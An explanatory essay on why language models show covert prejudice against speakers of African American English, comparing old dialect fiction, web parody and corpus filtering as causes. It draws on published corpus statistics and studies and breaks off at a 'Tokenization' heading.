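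Anderwald examines the enregisterment of "ain't" in nineteenth-century American newspapers in a chapter of *Register and Discourse through the Lens of Corpus Linguistics* (2026), edited by Yáñez-Bouza, González-Álvarez and Rama-Martínez. "Ain't" belongs to many dialects, and it matters more here because it is one of the eight features that Hofmann and colleagues found to bring out stereotypes in language models.

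The way authors write Black speech has also lasted. *A usage-based account for the historical reflexes of ain't in AAE* compares the dialogue of AAE-speaking characters in nineteenth-century and present-day fiction. Nearly all the uses of "ain't" in AAE already appear in the older works, and some have become more common since. Fiction alone can't show whether this increase reflects a change in how people speak or only in how authors imitate them.

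### Measuring what goes with dialect

A reader can judge whether one portrayal is demeaning, but has to count to find out how often dialect and insults occur together in a large corpus.

Keyword comparison tests whether a word is more common in one collection of text than in a reference corpus. In an invented example, "ignorant" occurs 12 times in 10,000 words from scenes with dialect speakers and 27 times in 90,000 words from other scenes. The rates are 1.2 and 0.3 per 1,000 words, so the word is four times as common in the dialect scenes. Researchers often report this as a log ratio, in which each doubling adds 1, so a ratio of four gives 2.

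A difference like this could be a coincidence, so the researcher also works out how many occurrences to expect if the word were equally common everywhere. The dialect scenes make up a tenth of the text, so they should contain a tenth of the 39 occurrences, or 3.9, and the other scenes should contain 35.1. The log-likelihood statistic measures how far the real counts are from these expected ones:

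$$G^2 = 2\left[12\ln\frac{12}{3.9}+27\ln\frac{27}{35.1}\right]\approx 12.8$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 10.83 less than one time in a thousand, so "ignorant" counts as a keyword of the dialect scenes.

The log ratio measures the size of a difference, while log-likelihood measures the strength of the evidence for it. In Brown's corpus, spellings that suggest a Black character's pronunciation became about 1.8 times as common after 1830, with a very high log-likelihood of 212. Eye dialect increased more, to about 2.4 times its earlier rate, but its log-likelihood was only 10 because there were far fewer examples.

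Collocation is the tendency of two words to occur near each other more often than chance would predict. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a common measure of it, and it also works for a word and a type of passage. Suppose that a corpus has 10,000 passages, of which 500 contain dialect, 200 contain "ignorant" and 40 contain both. If *d* stands for dialect and *w* for the word, then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(d,w)=\log_2\frac{p(d,w)}{p(d)\,p(w)}=\log_2\frac{0.004}{0.05\times0.02}=2$$

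By chance, only 10 passages would contain both, so the real number is four times as high as expected.

PMI is closely related to the matched guise probing score. "Ignorant" appears in 40 of the 500 dialect passages (8 percent) and in 160 of the other 9,500 (about 1.7 percent). The first rate is 4.75 times the second, and the log of that ratio is exactly the word's PMI with dialect minus its PMI with the other passages. Matched guise probing compares the same kind of probabilities, but takes them from a model's predictions about a writer. A researcher could therefore calculate the PMI difference from a training corpus and the probing score from the model trained on it, then check whether the same words are most associated with dialect in both. Agreement wouldn't prove that the corpus caused the prejudice, but a complete lack of agreement would count against this view.

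PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a word occurs in only one passage, and that passage happens to contain dialect, its PMI is 4.3, much higher than the score for "ignorant". Researchers therefore combine PMI with a minimum count or a significance test, or use a significance test alone.

Algee-Hewitt, Porter and Walser, in *Representations Of Race*, took the last approach with 193 works of American fiction published between 1789 and 1964. They listed terms for nationalities, ethnic groups and races, then used Fisher's exact test, which works even with small counts, to find the words that occurred near each term unusually often. In nineteenth-century works, "foreign" appeared unusually often near the names of European countries, while "American" distinctively described African Americans. By the mid-twentieth century, the language around African Americans had shifted toward words such as "descent"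 and "blood".

These results show that a few hundred books are enough to reveal how associations change over time. But the researchers started from words that name a group, so their findings concern overt descriptions of race. A proper test of the first view would start from dialect features, such as "he be" or "dat", and look for insults near them.

### Dialect without mockery

Black authors wrote some of the best-known dialect literature in America, and they used dialect for their own purposes. In Charles Chesnutt's *The Conjure Woman* (1899), a formerly enslaved man named Julius tells stories in heavy dialect to a white couple from the North. In the first, he warns them not to buy a vineyard that he says is under a spell. The husband buys it anyway and learns that Julius has been making money from the grapes. Julius is shrewd, and some of his stories describe how slavery separated families.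 In Paul Laurence Dunbar's poem "An Ante-Bellum Sermon" (1895), a preacher tells enslaved listeners about Moses freeing his people and keeps insisting, unconvincingly, that he is only talking about the Bible.

Literary scholars also disagree about white authors of the period. Some see their dialect writing mainly as mockery by an educated elite, while others find sympathy and social criticism in it. Overfelt (2017), in *Dialogue and "Dialect"*, objects that critics still sort the speech of characters in American fiction from around 1900 into standard English and dialect.

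These works make it harder to measure demeaning text by counting dialect spellings. Julius's speech is spelled much like that of the comic servants in plantation stories by white authors, so a program that searched for "dat" would count both. A program that looked for insults near dialect could also misclassify Chesnutt's stories, because the husband, who narrates the framing story in standard English, is often condescending about Julius. Only a reader who follows the plot can see that Chesnutt doesn't share his attitude.

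A language model might make the same mistake. Small models mostly learn which words occur together, so they could pick up the husband's condescension and miss the irony. Larger models can follow a plot much better. Chesnutt's fiction is evidence that printed dialect isn't always demeaning, but a model trained on it wouldn't necessarily become less prejudiced.

### Parody on the web

The Oakland school board's decision in December 1996 prompted many online parodies. *Double Standards*, an essay on the controversy, reports that a search with AltaVista, then a leading search engine, found almost 5,000 websites containing the word "ebonics". Some were helpful, but more had titles such as "The Ebonics translator (Patent Pending)". Other groups were parodied too, with names including "Hebonics" and "Bubba-onics".

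Ronkin and Karn (1999), in *Mock Ebonics*, examined 23 of these parody pages, which contained 270,188 words, and analyzed nine of them closely. The nine were long, with 225,726 words between them, or 84 percent of the total. Ronkin and Karn identified four kinds of strategy that the writers used to make AAE and its speakers look inferior:

- **Graphemic-phonetic:** altered spellings and the pronunciations they suggest.
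- **Grammatical:** imitations of the dialect's sentence structure and word forms.
- **Semantic:** choices of words and their meanings.
- **Pragmatic:** the way the supposed speakers use language in a situation, such as how they address people.

Ronkin and Karn based this analysis on Hill's account of Mock Spanish, the joking use of Spanish by white English speakers in the United States. In *Mock Spanish*, Hill describes four strategies, including giving Spanish words a negative meaning, adding Spanish endings to English words, and deliberately mispronouncing Spanish. Mock Spanish and the Ebonics parodies can both work without an insult, because the imitation itself makes the speakers look ridiculous. According to Ronkin and Karn, the parodies also had a political message, which shifted the blame for African American students' poor school results from a racist society to the students and their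 communities.

Imitation continued in film and on the internet. Bucholtz and Lopez examined 59 Hollywood films from 1976 to 2008 in which white middle-class characters use features of AAE, usually for comic effect. The actors were not fluent in the dialect and relied on its most stereotypical features, often in places where AAE speakers wouldn't use them. *Online Imagined Black English* describes similar imitation online, where people who aren't Black often borrow AAE and treat it as general slang.

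These films stereotype Black men as hard "thugs" rather than the devoted servants of the older fiction. The white characters imitate the "thug" to seem cool, tough and sexually confident, and much of the joke is how badly they do it. If models learned from portrayals like these, we would expect them to associate AAE with aggression more than with laziness.

Imitators also tend to pack many stereotypical features into a short text. Hofmann and colleagues found that sentences with at least three AAE features brought out the stereotypes more strongly than sentences with only one. This may be because text full of dialect features looks more like parody, and the model has learned what tends to accompany parody. But the result would be the same if each feature carried some stigma of its own.

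### The argument that filters let covert racism through

In their 2024 *Nature* article, Hofmann and colleagues use Mock Ebonics to help explain why models show more covert prejudice than overt prejudice. They propose this explanation in the discussion of their results and did not test it directly. It has five steps:

1. Web text contains overt racism, such as open insults against Black people, and also covert racism, such as parodies of AAE.
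2. Language models pick up the prejudices in their training text.
3. People, including AI developers, generally recognize overt racism but often don't notice the covert kind.
4. Developers therefore filter out much of the overt racism and use training on human feedback to suppress what remains, but have no comparable measures against covert racism.
5. Covert racism therefore gets into the finished model largely intact.

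For the first step, Hofmann and colleagues cite Ronkin and Karn, who showed that such parodies existed but not that any training corpus contains them. Common Crawl began collecting web pages in 2008, so it could include a parody from 1997 only if someone had kept or copied the page. Researchers have since found demeaning AAE text in C4, which makes this step more plausible.

The evidence for the second step comes from studies that link other prejudices in models to their pretraining text. Hofmann and colleagues add that the amount of dialect prejudice varies between models with different training corpora. However, those models also differ in size and design, and larger versions trained on the same text generally had more covert prejudice. This effect of size is still compatible with the first view, since a larger model can learn more of the patterns in its text, including the unpleasant ones.

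The part of the fourth step about human feedback has the strongest evidence. Training on human feedback made GPT-3.5's overt stereotypes more favorable than GPT-3's but left the covert ones about the same. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that common datasets for this training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE equally.

There is less evidence about filters. A table of adjectives in the preprint by Hofmann and colleagues allows a rough comparison of GPT-2 with T5. Google had filtered T5's training text, C4, with a block list. The two models have the same top five covert adjectives for AAE speakers, in a slightly different order, but very different overt adjectives for African Americans. GPT-2's include "dirty", "suspicious" and "aggressive", while T5's are "radical", "passionate", "musical", "artistic" and "ambitious". This would fit a block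 list that removed overt racism and left the covert kind. But T5 also differs from GPT-2 in design and corpus, so the block list may not be the reason.

Mock Ebonics is also an awkward example of covert racism. Its pages named the dialect and openly ridiculed the people who speak it, and most readers would recognize this as hostile. Such a page could still get past a block list if it contained none of the listed words, because a simple filter checks only for particular words, even when people would notice the racism.

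If all five steps are correct, they explain why covert prejudice survives training, but they don't show that mockery is its main source. The prejudice could also come from text that treats dialect as a mistake or mentions it mainly in connection with crime, and filters for overt racism would let that text through too.

### How much old print reaches a model

The models' stereotypes resemble those Americans held in 1933, which suggests old books as a source. But the models could instead have learned them from later text, because later authors have kept repeating the old stereotypes and historians quote them to criticize them.

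The individual adjectives don't match any one period well either. "Dirty" is the word that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 all associate most strongly with AAE, yet it isn't among the top five in any of the four surveys of human stereotypes, from 1933 to 2012. GPT-4's covert list shares one word with the 1933 survey ("ignorant") and two with the 2012 survey ("aggressive" and "loud"). These overlaps are too small to date the source of the prejudice, but they give no reason to place it in the 1930s rather than later.

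Nobody has yet counted how much demeaning dialect text from old print ends up in language models' training data, but the makeup of the open corpora gives a rough idea of the limits. C4 and FineWeb come entirely from Common Crawl, so they contain old books only where someone has put the text on a web page. The Pile has a separate collection of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, all published before 1919. This collection makes up about 1.3 percent of the corpus by size, but about 2 percent of the text used in training, because The Pile's builders repeated some sources.

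Only a small part of that text is dialect. The dialect speech in Brown's corpus makes up 0.64 percent of the nearly 8 million words in the works it came from, even though Brown chose those works because they contained dialect. The true proportion is somewhat higher, since Brown took only about 1,000 words from each character with a long speaking part. If the Gutenberg books had the same proportion, their dialect speech would make up less than one word in 10,000 of The Pile. This is only a rough guess, because American fiction might raise the figure and the many books with no dialect would lower it.

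Copyright tilts the book collections toward older work. In the United States, books published before 1931 are out of copyright in 2026, so anyone can include them, while most recent books need permission or a legal defense. The Pile originally included Books3, a collection of mostly recent books about nine times the size of the Pile's Gutenberg collection. Books3 went offline in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, and most of the remaining book text is old. But this tilt affects only books, which are a small part of most open corpora, and it favors the decades before 1931 over the 1930s.

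A small amount of demeaning text could still have a noticeable effect, because the effect depends on that text's share of the dialect text, not of the whole corpus. In the worked example above, "ignorant" was 4.75 times as common in dialect passages as in others. Suppose that a fraction *m* of the dialect text in a corpus follows that pattern, and that in the rest the word is no more common than in standard English. The word would then be 1 + 3.75*m* times as common in the dialect text overall as in standard English. In the early models, switching from SAE to AAE raised the stereotypical adjectives by about 10 percent relative to the others. For an increase of that size, *m* would only need to be 0.027, or less than 3 percent of the dialect text. The starting figures are invented, and a model doesn't simply reproduce the proportions in its training text, but the calculation shows why a low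 share of the corpus doesn't rule out old print as a source. AAE is scarce in every open corpus that Deas and colleagues examined, so a modest number of parodies or old novels could make up a substantial part of what a model learns about it.

The dialect features are better evidence against old print as the main source. In Brown's corpus, the features that most clearly set Black characters apart were "d" for "th", "b" for "v", shortened consonant clusters, and "massa". The most widespread verb features were a missing "is" and verbs that don't change their form. In the experiments of Hofmann and colleagues, habitual "be" affected the models most, and "finna" also had a clear effect. Both are much more typical of recent writing, including web parody and social media, than of nineteenth-century British fiction.

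Researchers could test this with matched guise probing, comparing sentences that contain old literary spellings such as "dat" and "hab" with the same sentences written with modern AAE features. If old print is the main source of the stereotypes, the literary spellings should bring them out more strongly. Researchers could also test a model trained only on old text, since it could not have learned its associations from the web.

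## Second view: the stigma comes from how training text is selected

On the second view, models pick up the stigma because the training corpora contain so little everyday writing by speakers of African American English (AAE). If that writing filled the corpora, a few thousand parodies and old novels would make little difference to what a model learns about these speakers. But people use AAE mostly in conversation, which rarely reaches the web. Filters then discard much of the AAE that is there, and a large part of what remains is song lyrics, advertising copy and imitation. A model has little else to learn the dialect from, so what it learns about millions of speakers comes mostly from this remaining text.

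This would explain why the prejudice isn't limited to AAE, since any variety that people speak more than they write will be scarce in text. It could also explain why models' output sometimes differs from public opinion, as it does on whether German dialect speakers are friendly. The output of a model trained on a representative sample of German opinion should have reflected the public's view.

### How much AAE the corpora contain

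Deas and colleagues used a dialect classifier to measure how scarce AAE is in the 12 corpora they examined.

| Corpus | Share of documents classed as AAE |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| OLMo-mix | 0.02% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
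| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

Four of the corpora were too large to search completely, so the researchers took a sample of each. The figure for RedPajama-v2 could be off by 0.09 percentage points in either direction.

Deas and colleagues call AAE underrepresented compared with the US population. That is a high benchmark, because even a fair sample of American writing would contain much less AAE than a fair sample of American speech.

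Filtering also seems to matter, judging by the corpora at the two ends of the table. RedPajama-v2 is relatively lightly filtered and has the most AAE. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the pages of FineWeb that a classifier rates as educational, and its share of AAE is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's already small share.

C4 allows a more direct comparison because there is also a version made without its block list of offensive words. AAE makes up 0.11 percent of that version. The block list therefore removed more than a third of the AAE documents, but even if they were all restored, only about one document in 900 would be in AAE. Most of the scarcity in C4 must come from earlier filters or from the web itself.

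### The classifier behind the counts

Nobody can read billions of documents, so all of these figures depend on software that recognizes AAE. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) built the classifier from 59.2 million tweets by users who had shared their location. The researchers looked up the racial makeup of the neighborhood each tweet came from, then trained a statistical model with separate vocabularies for four census groups (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian). The model assigns each word in a text to one of these vocabularies, and the text's AAE score is the share of its words assigned to the Black-aligned one.

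In simplified form, the probability that a word *w* belongs to vocabulary *k* is

$$p(k\mid w)=\frac{p(w\mid k)\,\theta_k}{\sum_j p(w\mid j)\,\theta_j}$$

where *p*(*w* | *k*) is how common the word is in that vocabulary and *θ* is the share of the text that belongs to each vocabulary. Suppose that "finna" is 50 times as common in the Black-aligned vocabulary as in each of the other three, and that all four start with equal shares. The probability that "finna" belongs to the Black-aligned vocabulary is then 50/53, or 94 percent.

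This works reasonably well on tweets. Blodgett and colleagues took 31 spellings that earlier studies had linked to AAE pronunciation, and 30 of them were more common in the Black-aligned vocabulary than elsewhere. "Sholl" (sure) was about 1,800 times as common. Habitual "be" was 12 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. But the classifier ignores word order, so it can't detect habitual "be" or a missing "is" as grammar. It responds to any word unusually common in tweets from Black neighborhoods, including the names of musicians.

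Deas and colleagues checked the classifier on web pages by asking three native speakers of AAE, all with some training in linguistics or computational linguistics, whether texts from C4 contained any features of the dialect. The last column below is the number of documents at each confidence level multiplied by the share that the annotators confirmed.

| Classifier's confidence | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features | Estimated AAE documents |
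|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,743 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,687 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,585 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 285 |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% | 28 |
| Total | 60,204 | 42% | about 25,300 |

More than half of the documents contained no AAE that a native speaker could identify, and the classifier was wrong most often when it was most confident. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms and artists such as Lil Wayne. A page that contains only such names lacks the many ordinary words that lower the score of a real conversation.

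Blodgett and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in their own tweet dataset, where AAE grammar was most common at scores between 0.7 and 0.8 and rarer above that. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) explains that a tweet can score high because of its author's neighborhood or because it contains many distinctive words. A web page has no neighborhood data, so its score depends only on its words.

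The 42 percent is a rough estimate, because only about a tenth of the texts the annotators read, or roughly 100, came from the lowest confidence level, which contains 70 percent of the documents. The table also omits about 220,000 C4 documents, none of which the annotators read. The classifier scored these below 0.5 but still counted them as AAE because no other vocabulary scored higher. If 42 percent of them were also AAE, the dialect's share of C4 would fall from 0.07 to about 0.03 percent.

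The classifier also makes the opposite mistake, missing AAE in long documents that are mostly in SAE, such as a novel with a few lines of dialogue. But even if it missed nine AAE documents for every one it counted, the dialect would still make up less than 1 percent of C4. The exact figures are unreliable, but AAE is certainly scarce in C4.

### What the remaining AAE is like

Deas and colleagues argue that the small sample of AAE in C4 is also unrepresentative, and their first example is song lyrics. About 12 percent of the AAE documents in C4 share a run of at least eight tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics. This method probably misses some songs, because a changed spelling ("goin" for "going") breaks the match. It may also catch some documents by accident, since eight tokens can be an ordinary six-word phrase.

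Rap lyrics are real AAE, and there is nothing wrong with a model learning from them. But rappers perform for an audience, often in character, and pretraining documents are seldom labeled as performances. If a model learned AAE mainly from rap, its training text would show AAE speakers boasting and threatening much more often than asking everyday questions.

Much of the rest may not come from AAE speakers. The annotators judged 51 percent of the C4 texts with AAE features unlikely to be written by a native speaker. Of these, 70 percent didn't seem to be written by a human. The others included posts from company accounts on social media, one of which told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below", and forum posts that exaggerated the dialect. So about 15 percent of the texts with AAE features look like people imitating AAE. The true figure may be lower, because annotators in an earlier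 study judged 21 percent of human-written AAE texts to be unnatural or not human.

The annotators also judged 28.9 percent of the texts inappropriate for a language model to write, and 24.5 percent likely to reinforce stereotypes. The texts judged inappropriate weren't necessarily demeaning. Many contained swear words that their writers had respelled or partly hidden with asterisks, and the annotators found one such text inappropriate but not at all stereotypical.

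The figure for stereotypes is weaker still, because the annotators barely agreed on what counted as one. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is how often two people agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose that two annotators each see a stereotype in a quarter of the texts. By chance, both would say yes to 1 text in 16 and both would say no to 9 in 16, so they would agree 62.5 percent of the time. If they really did agree 62.5 percent of the time, kappa would be 0, and if they always agreed, it would be 1. For stereotypes, kappa was −0.021, slightly worse than chance. It was 0.747 for whether a text contained AAE features and 0.619 for whether a native speaker wrote it.

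Deas and colleagues expected some disagreement because they wanted the annotators' personal reactions and deliberately gave no detailed definition of a stereotype. The kappa for stereotypes is also uncertain, since each pair of annotators shared only about 14 texts. The 24.5 percent is best read as how often an individual AAE speaker found a text stereotypical, and a different group might give a very different number.

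Even a much lower number could matter, because less than 3 percent was enough in the earlier calculation with invented word frequencies. But stereotypical texts in C4 support the first view as much as this one. On the second view, selection also increased their share of the text.

### How filters remove dialect

Filters remove most of a raw web crawl before a model is trained on it. In the data that *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examines, a filter for English leaves 28.2 percent of the text, and the full set of rules behind the RefinedWeb corpus leaves 13 percent. Most of the discarded text is junk or in other languages, but each kind of filter can also remove text in nonstandard dialects.

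**Language filters** keep documents that a program identifies as English. Blodgett and colleagues found that langid.py, a popular one, classed 13.2 percent of Black-aligned tweets as not English, compared with 7.6 percent of white-aligned ones. They read 300 of the tweets that langid.py and Twitter's own software had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. C4's builders used a different program and required 99 percent confidence that a page was English. The gap is probably smaller for web pages, which are longer than tweets and give the program more text to judge.

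The block list that C4's builders used was first made to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. Using the classifier by Blodgett and colleagues, they found that the list removed 42 percent of AAE documents and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in white-aligned English. The counts by Deas and colleagues imply a similar figure for AAE, 37 percent, but both teams used the same classifier, so its mistakes affect both figures.

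The gap exists partly because the list includes a word that many Black speakers use among themselves but that is a slur when outsiders use it. The list also removed a lot of harmless text. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the excluded documents by topic and found that only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups. The others included pages about medicine, science and law.

The block list also changed which AAE features are common in C4. Sentences with no "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most frequent AAE construction before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. Deas and colleagues suggest this could affect some speakers more than others, depending on their region and class.

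Block lists are now rarely used. Of the corpora that *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined, C4 was the only one whose builders had explicitly filtered out toxic text. AAE is just as rare in several corpora that never had a block list.

**Quality classifiers.** These score a document by how closely it resembles text that the developers consider good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They trained it to tell Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of Common Crawl. Each word or short phrase gets a weight *w*, and for a document that contains phrase *i* a number of times *x*, the score is

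$$P(\text{high quality})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_i w_i x_i)}}$$

where *b* is a constant. In an invented example, a page whose weights and constant add up to 0.4 scores 0.60. If it also contains "he ain't" and "they was", and each has a weight of −0.5 because it is rare in Wikipedia and in books, the total falls to −0.6 and the score to 0.35. The page might not survive, even though it contains nothing offensive.

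Gururangan and colleagues tested the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was small. For example, doubling local home values raised the average score by about 1 percentage point. All the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

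Topic and style mattered more. Among opinion articles, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than those that didn't. That would put personal, conversational writing, where AAE is most likely to appear, at a disadvantage. The researchers looked at where the schools were, not at the students' dialects, so the study supports this view only indirectly.

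In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found evidence against this view. They ran ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners described themselves. Because informal language often counts as low quality, they expected the filters to remove more pages by individuals than by organizations, but every filter generally favored individuals' pages. One widely used set of rules removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organizations' pages, partly because company pages were often short and repetitive. This means filters don't simply favor the most professional writing, but the study didn't measure dialect, and most people who write about themselves on a website probably use something close to the standard dialect.

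Some developers now ask a language model to rate documents against a written definition of quality, a method that *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reviews. If that model is already prejudiced against AAE, its ratings could pass the prejudice on to the next model by influencing which text is selected for training. Other developers have become less strict. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, still uses a quality classifier on web pages, but with a threshold so low that it should remove only the worst pages.

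Developers train toxicity classifiers on comments that people have labeled as toxic or acceptable, so the classifiers also learn the labelers' attitudes. Gururangan and colleagues cite research showing that the decisions of Perspective, a popular hate speech detector, match those of white, conservative, female labelers, who tend to see AAE as more toxic.

Toxicity classifiers probably remove less text overall than quality classifiers. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of well-known people each removed. Three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1 percent, two word lists removed between 0.4 and 4.2 percent, and two quality classifiers removed between 11 and 45 percent. These figures don't measure how much text the filters removed from each dialect. C4's block list shows that a filter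 can remove little text overall and still remove a large part of the text in one dialect.

Deas and colleagues directly tested how 16 filters score dialect. Most were quality classifiers, but some were language or toxicity filters. They took 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier labeled as AAE with at least 80 percent confidence, and the same number that it labeled as white-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave higher average scores to the white-aligned documents. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text, which suggests that prestigious reference text is not always the problem.

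The dialect classifier's errors make this result much less certain than it looks. In C4, the annotators found AAE features in only 30 percent of the documents above the same 80 percent threshold. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents in the test were not AAE, and some of the filters may have given low scores to lists of rappers and search terms. The "AAE" documents were also about a third shorter, and Gururangan and colleagues found that shorter texts score lower. Average scores also don't show how many documents a filter would remove, which depends on the cutoff.

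A second test used texts that were more certainly AAE: interview transcripts, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the transcripts the highest scores, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The test included no SAE text for comparison, but the filters seem to score natural AAE speech higher than rap. But transcripts of everyday conversation are rare online. Deas and colleagues conclude that where developers get their text may matter more than how they filter it.

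Outsiders can't check whether the same is true of the leading commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about their filters, often describing them in a sentence or two. The Dolma corpus developers were an exception and tested their toxicity classifier on several varieties of English.

### One misleading source: Scots Wikipedia

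The distortion is usually spread over many websites, but for Scots, a close relative of English that many linguists consider a separate language, much of it came from one person. In August 2020, readers discovered that a teenager in North Carolina who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots edition of Wikipedia. The editor had begun at 12 and later became an administrator of the site. According to a Vice report quoted in Slashdot's *Most of Scottish Wikipedia Written By American in Mangled English*, the articles were in English, with misspellings that imitated a Scottish accent.

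Estimates of the editor's share of Scots Wikipedia differ. Wikipedia's own article, *Scots Wikipedia*, gives at least 20,000 articles, and Vice gave more than 23,000. The site had about 55,000 articles in 2018, so these counts are roughly 36 and 42 percent of the total. Input's *most of scottish wikipedia was written in garbled scots* puts the share at a third of all pages, while ArtsJournal quotes a figure of 49 percent from Engadget. It is safe to say the share was between a third and a half, though 49 percent is probably too high. Volunteers have since deleted most of the editor's articles, and the site now has about 34,000 in total.

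These articles mattered because Scots Wikipedia was one of the largest free collections of Scots online. Anyone who wanted Scots text to train a model would probably have started there, and might have trusted it more because it was Wikipedia. Deleting the articles doesn't remove them from existing copies. C4, for example, comes from a crawl in April 2019, although its language filter may have kept many of these pages out.

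The editor seems to have meant well and described the work as "years of my thinking I was doing good". Unlike Mock Ebonics, the articles misrepresented Scots without ridiculing the people who speak it. A model trained on them would probably write bad Scots, but it is much less clear that it would show prejudice against Scots speakers.

### Why would scarcity make judgments negative?

The main objection to this view, illustrated by Scots Wikipedia, is that a shortage of good dialect text explains why a model would interpret or write a dialect badly, but not why it would describe the speakers as lazy or aggressive. Many kinds of writing make up very little of the training text without leading models to disparage the writers.

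The experiments by Hofmann and colleagues strengthen the objection. Randomly damaged tweets did not evoke more of the stereotype than AAE did, and larger models were not less prejudiced. If the prejudice came from knowing too little about the dialect, both results should have been the opposite.

There is also a lot of AAE in training text, even though it makes up a small proportion of the total. Deas and colleagues counted 3.1 million AAE documents in Dolma. If only 42 percent are genuine, that still leaves 1.3 million, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

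Defenders of this view can reply that the remaining text is skewed as well as scarce. Let *m* be the share of a dialect's text that is demeaning before filtering, and let *s* be the fraction that survives the filter, with *d* for demeaning text and *o* for ordinary text. The demeaning share afterwards is

$$m'=\frac{m\,s_d}{m\,s_d+(1-m)\,s_o}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 dialect documents are demeaning. A block list might remove 42 percent of the ordinary ones, because they contain casual swearing, but only 6 percent of the demeaning ones, because their authors avoided the listed words. That would leave 522 ordinary documents and 94 demeaning ones, raising the demeaning share from 10 to 15 percent. If the filter removed both kinds at the same rate, the share would stay at 10 percent no matter how much text it discarded.

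The reply depends on whether filters remove ordinary AAE at a higher rate than demeaning AAE, and the little evidence available suggests the opposite. Deas and colleagues' annotators found fewer inappropriate and stereotypical texts in C4 than in the version without the block list. So the list removed much of the AAE, but what remained was apparently slightly less demeaning. This evidence is weak because the annotators disagreed about stereotypes, and nobody has done the same comparison for quality classifiers, which remove much more text.

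A better version of the reply concerns text about the dialect's speakers as well as text in the dialect. Many quality classifiers favor news and encyclopedia articles, which are nearly always in Standard English. If AAE speakers' own writing is missing, a model learns about them mainly from other writers, who may quote AAE mostly in reports about crime or celebrity feuds. Nobody has counted how often that happens, but Dodge and colleagues found something comparable for ethnic groups. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally charged words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent for "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4, also favored Jewish people over Arabs.

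This shows that the choice of source can change the associations in a corpus. As Dodge and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that those associations caused the model's bias. It also concerns groups named in the text, so it is evidence about overt bias.

None of these studies trained a language model on differently selected text to see whether its prejudice changed. Existing models allow only a crude comparison. In OpenWebText, an imitation of GPT-2's training collection, 0.03 percent of documents count as AAE. The share is more than twice as high in C4, which was used to train T5. Yet in Hofmann and colleagues' tests, T5's adjectives for AAE speakers agreed slightly more with the stereotypes of 1933 than GPT-2's did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the scarcity of AAE mattered most, although the two models also differ in size and design.

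## Third view: the stigma has no single source

On the third view, the stigma has many sources, so a search for the documents responsible would miss most of the cause. Dialect speakers can be put at a disadvantage when software splits their writing into tokens, when a model learns to predict it, when developers train the model on human preferences, and when the finished model answers a question. Ordinary text may also carry the stigma in small amounts, as when a style guide corrects "ain't" or only the cab driver in a novel drops his g's. Neither example is mockery, so few filters would catch such pages, and there could be millions of them.

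This view would explain why models with very different corpora show similar prejudice, and why that prejudice persisted through training on human preferences in the 2024 tests. Haq and Saldías hold a version of it. They trace the bias to pretraining, where AAE is scarce, and argue that later training on human preferences reinforces it.

The most detailed evidence comes from Yang's *The Dialect Tax*, published in August 2026. The "tax" is any disadvantage a dialect's speakers face, such as needing more tokens or getting fewer right answers. Yang concludes that it builds up at every stage, and that looking for one source distracts from the need to fix them all.

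Many of the experiments use ReDial, a benchmark from *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024). It contains more than 1,200 reasoning problems that people rewrote from SAE into AAE. When GPT-5.5 reasoned step by step, it solved 91.1 percent of Yang's SAE versions and 88.0 percent of the AAE ones. Across all the models and settings, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points.

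### Tokenization

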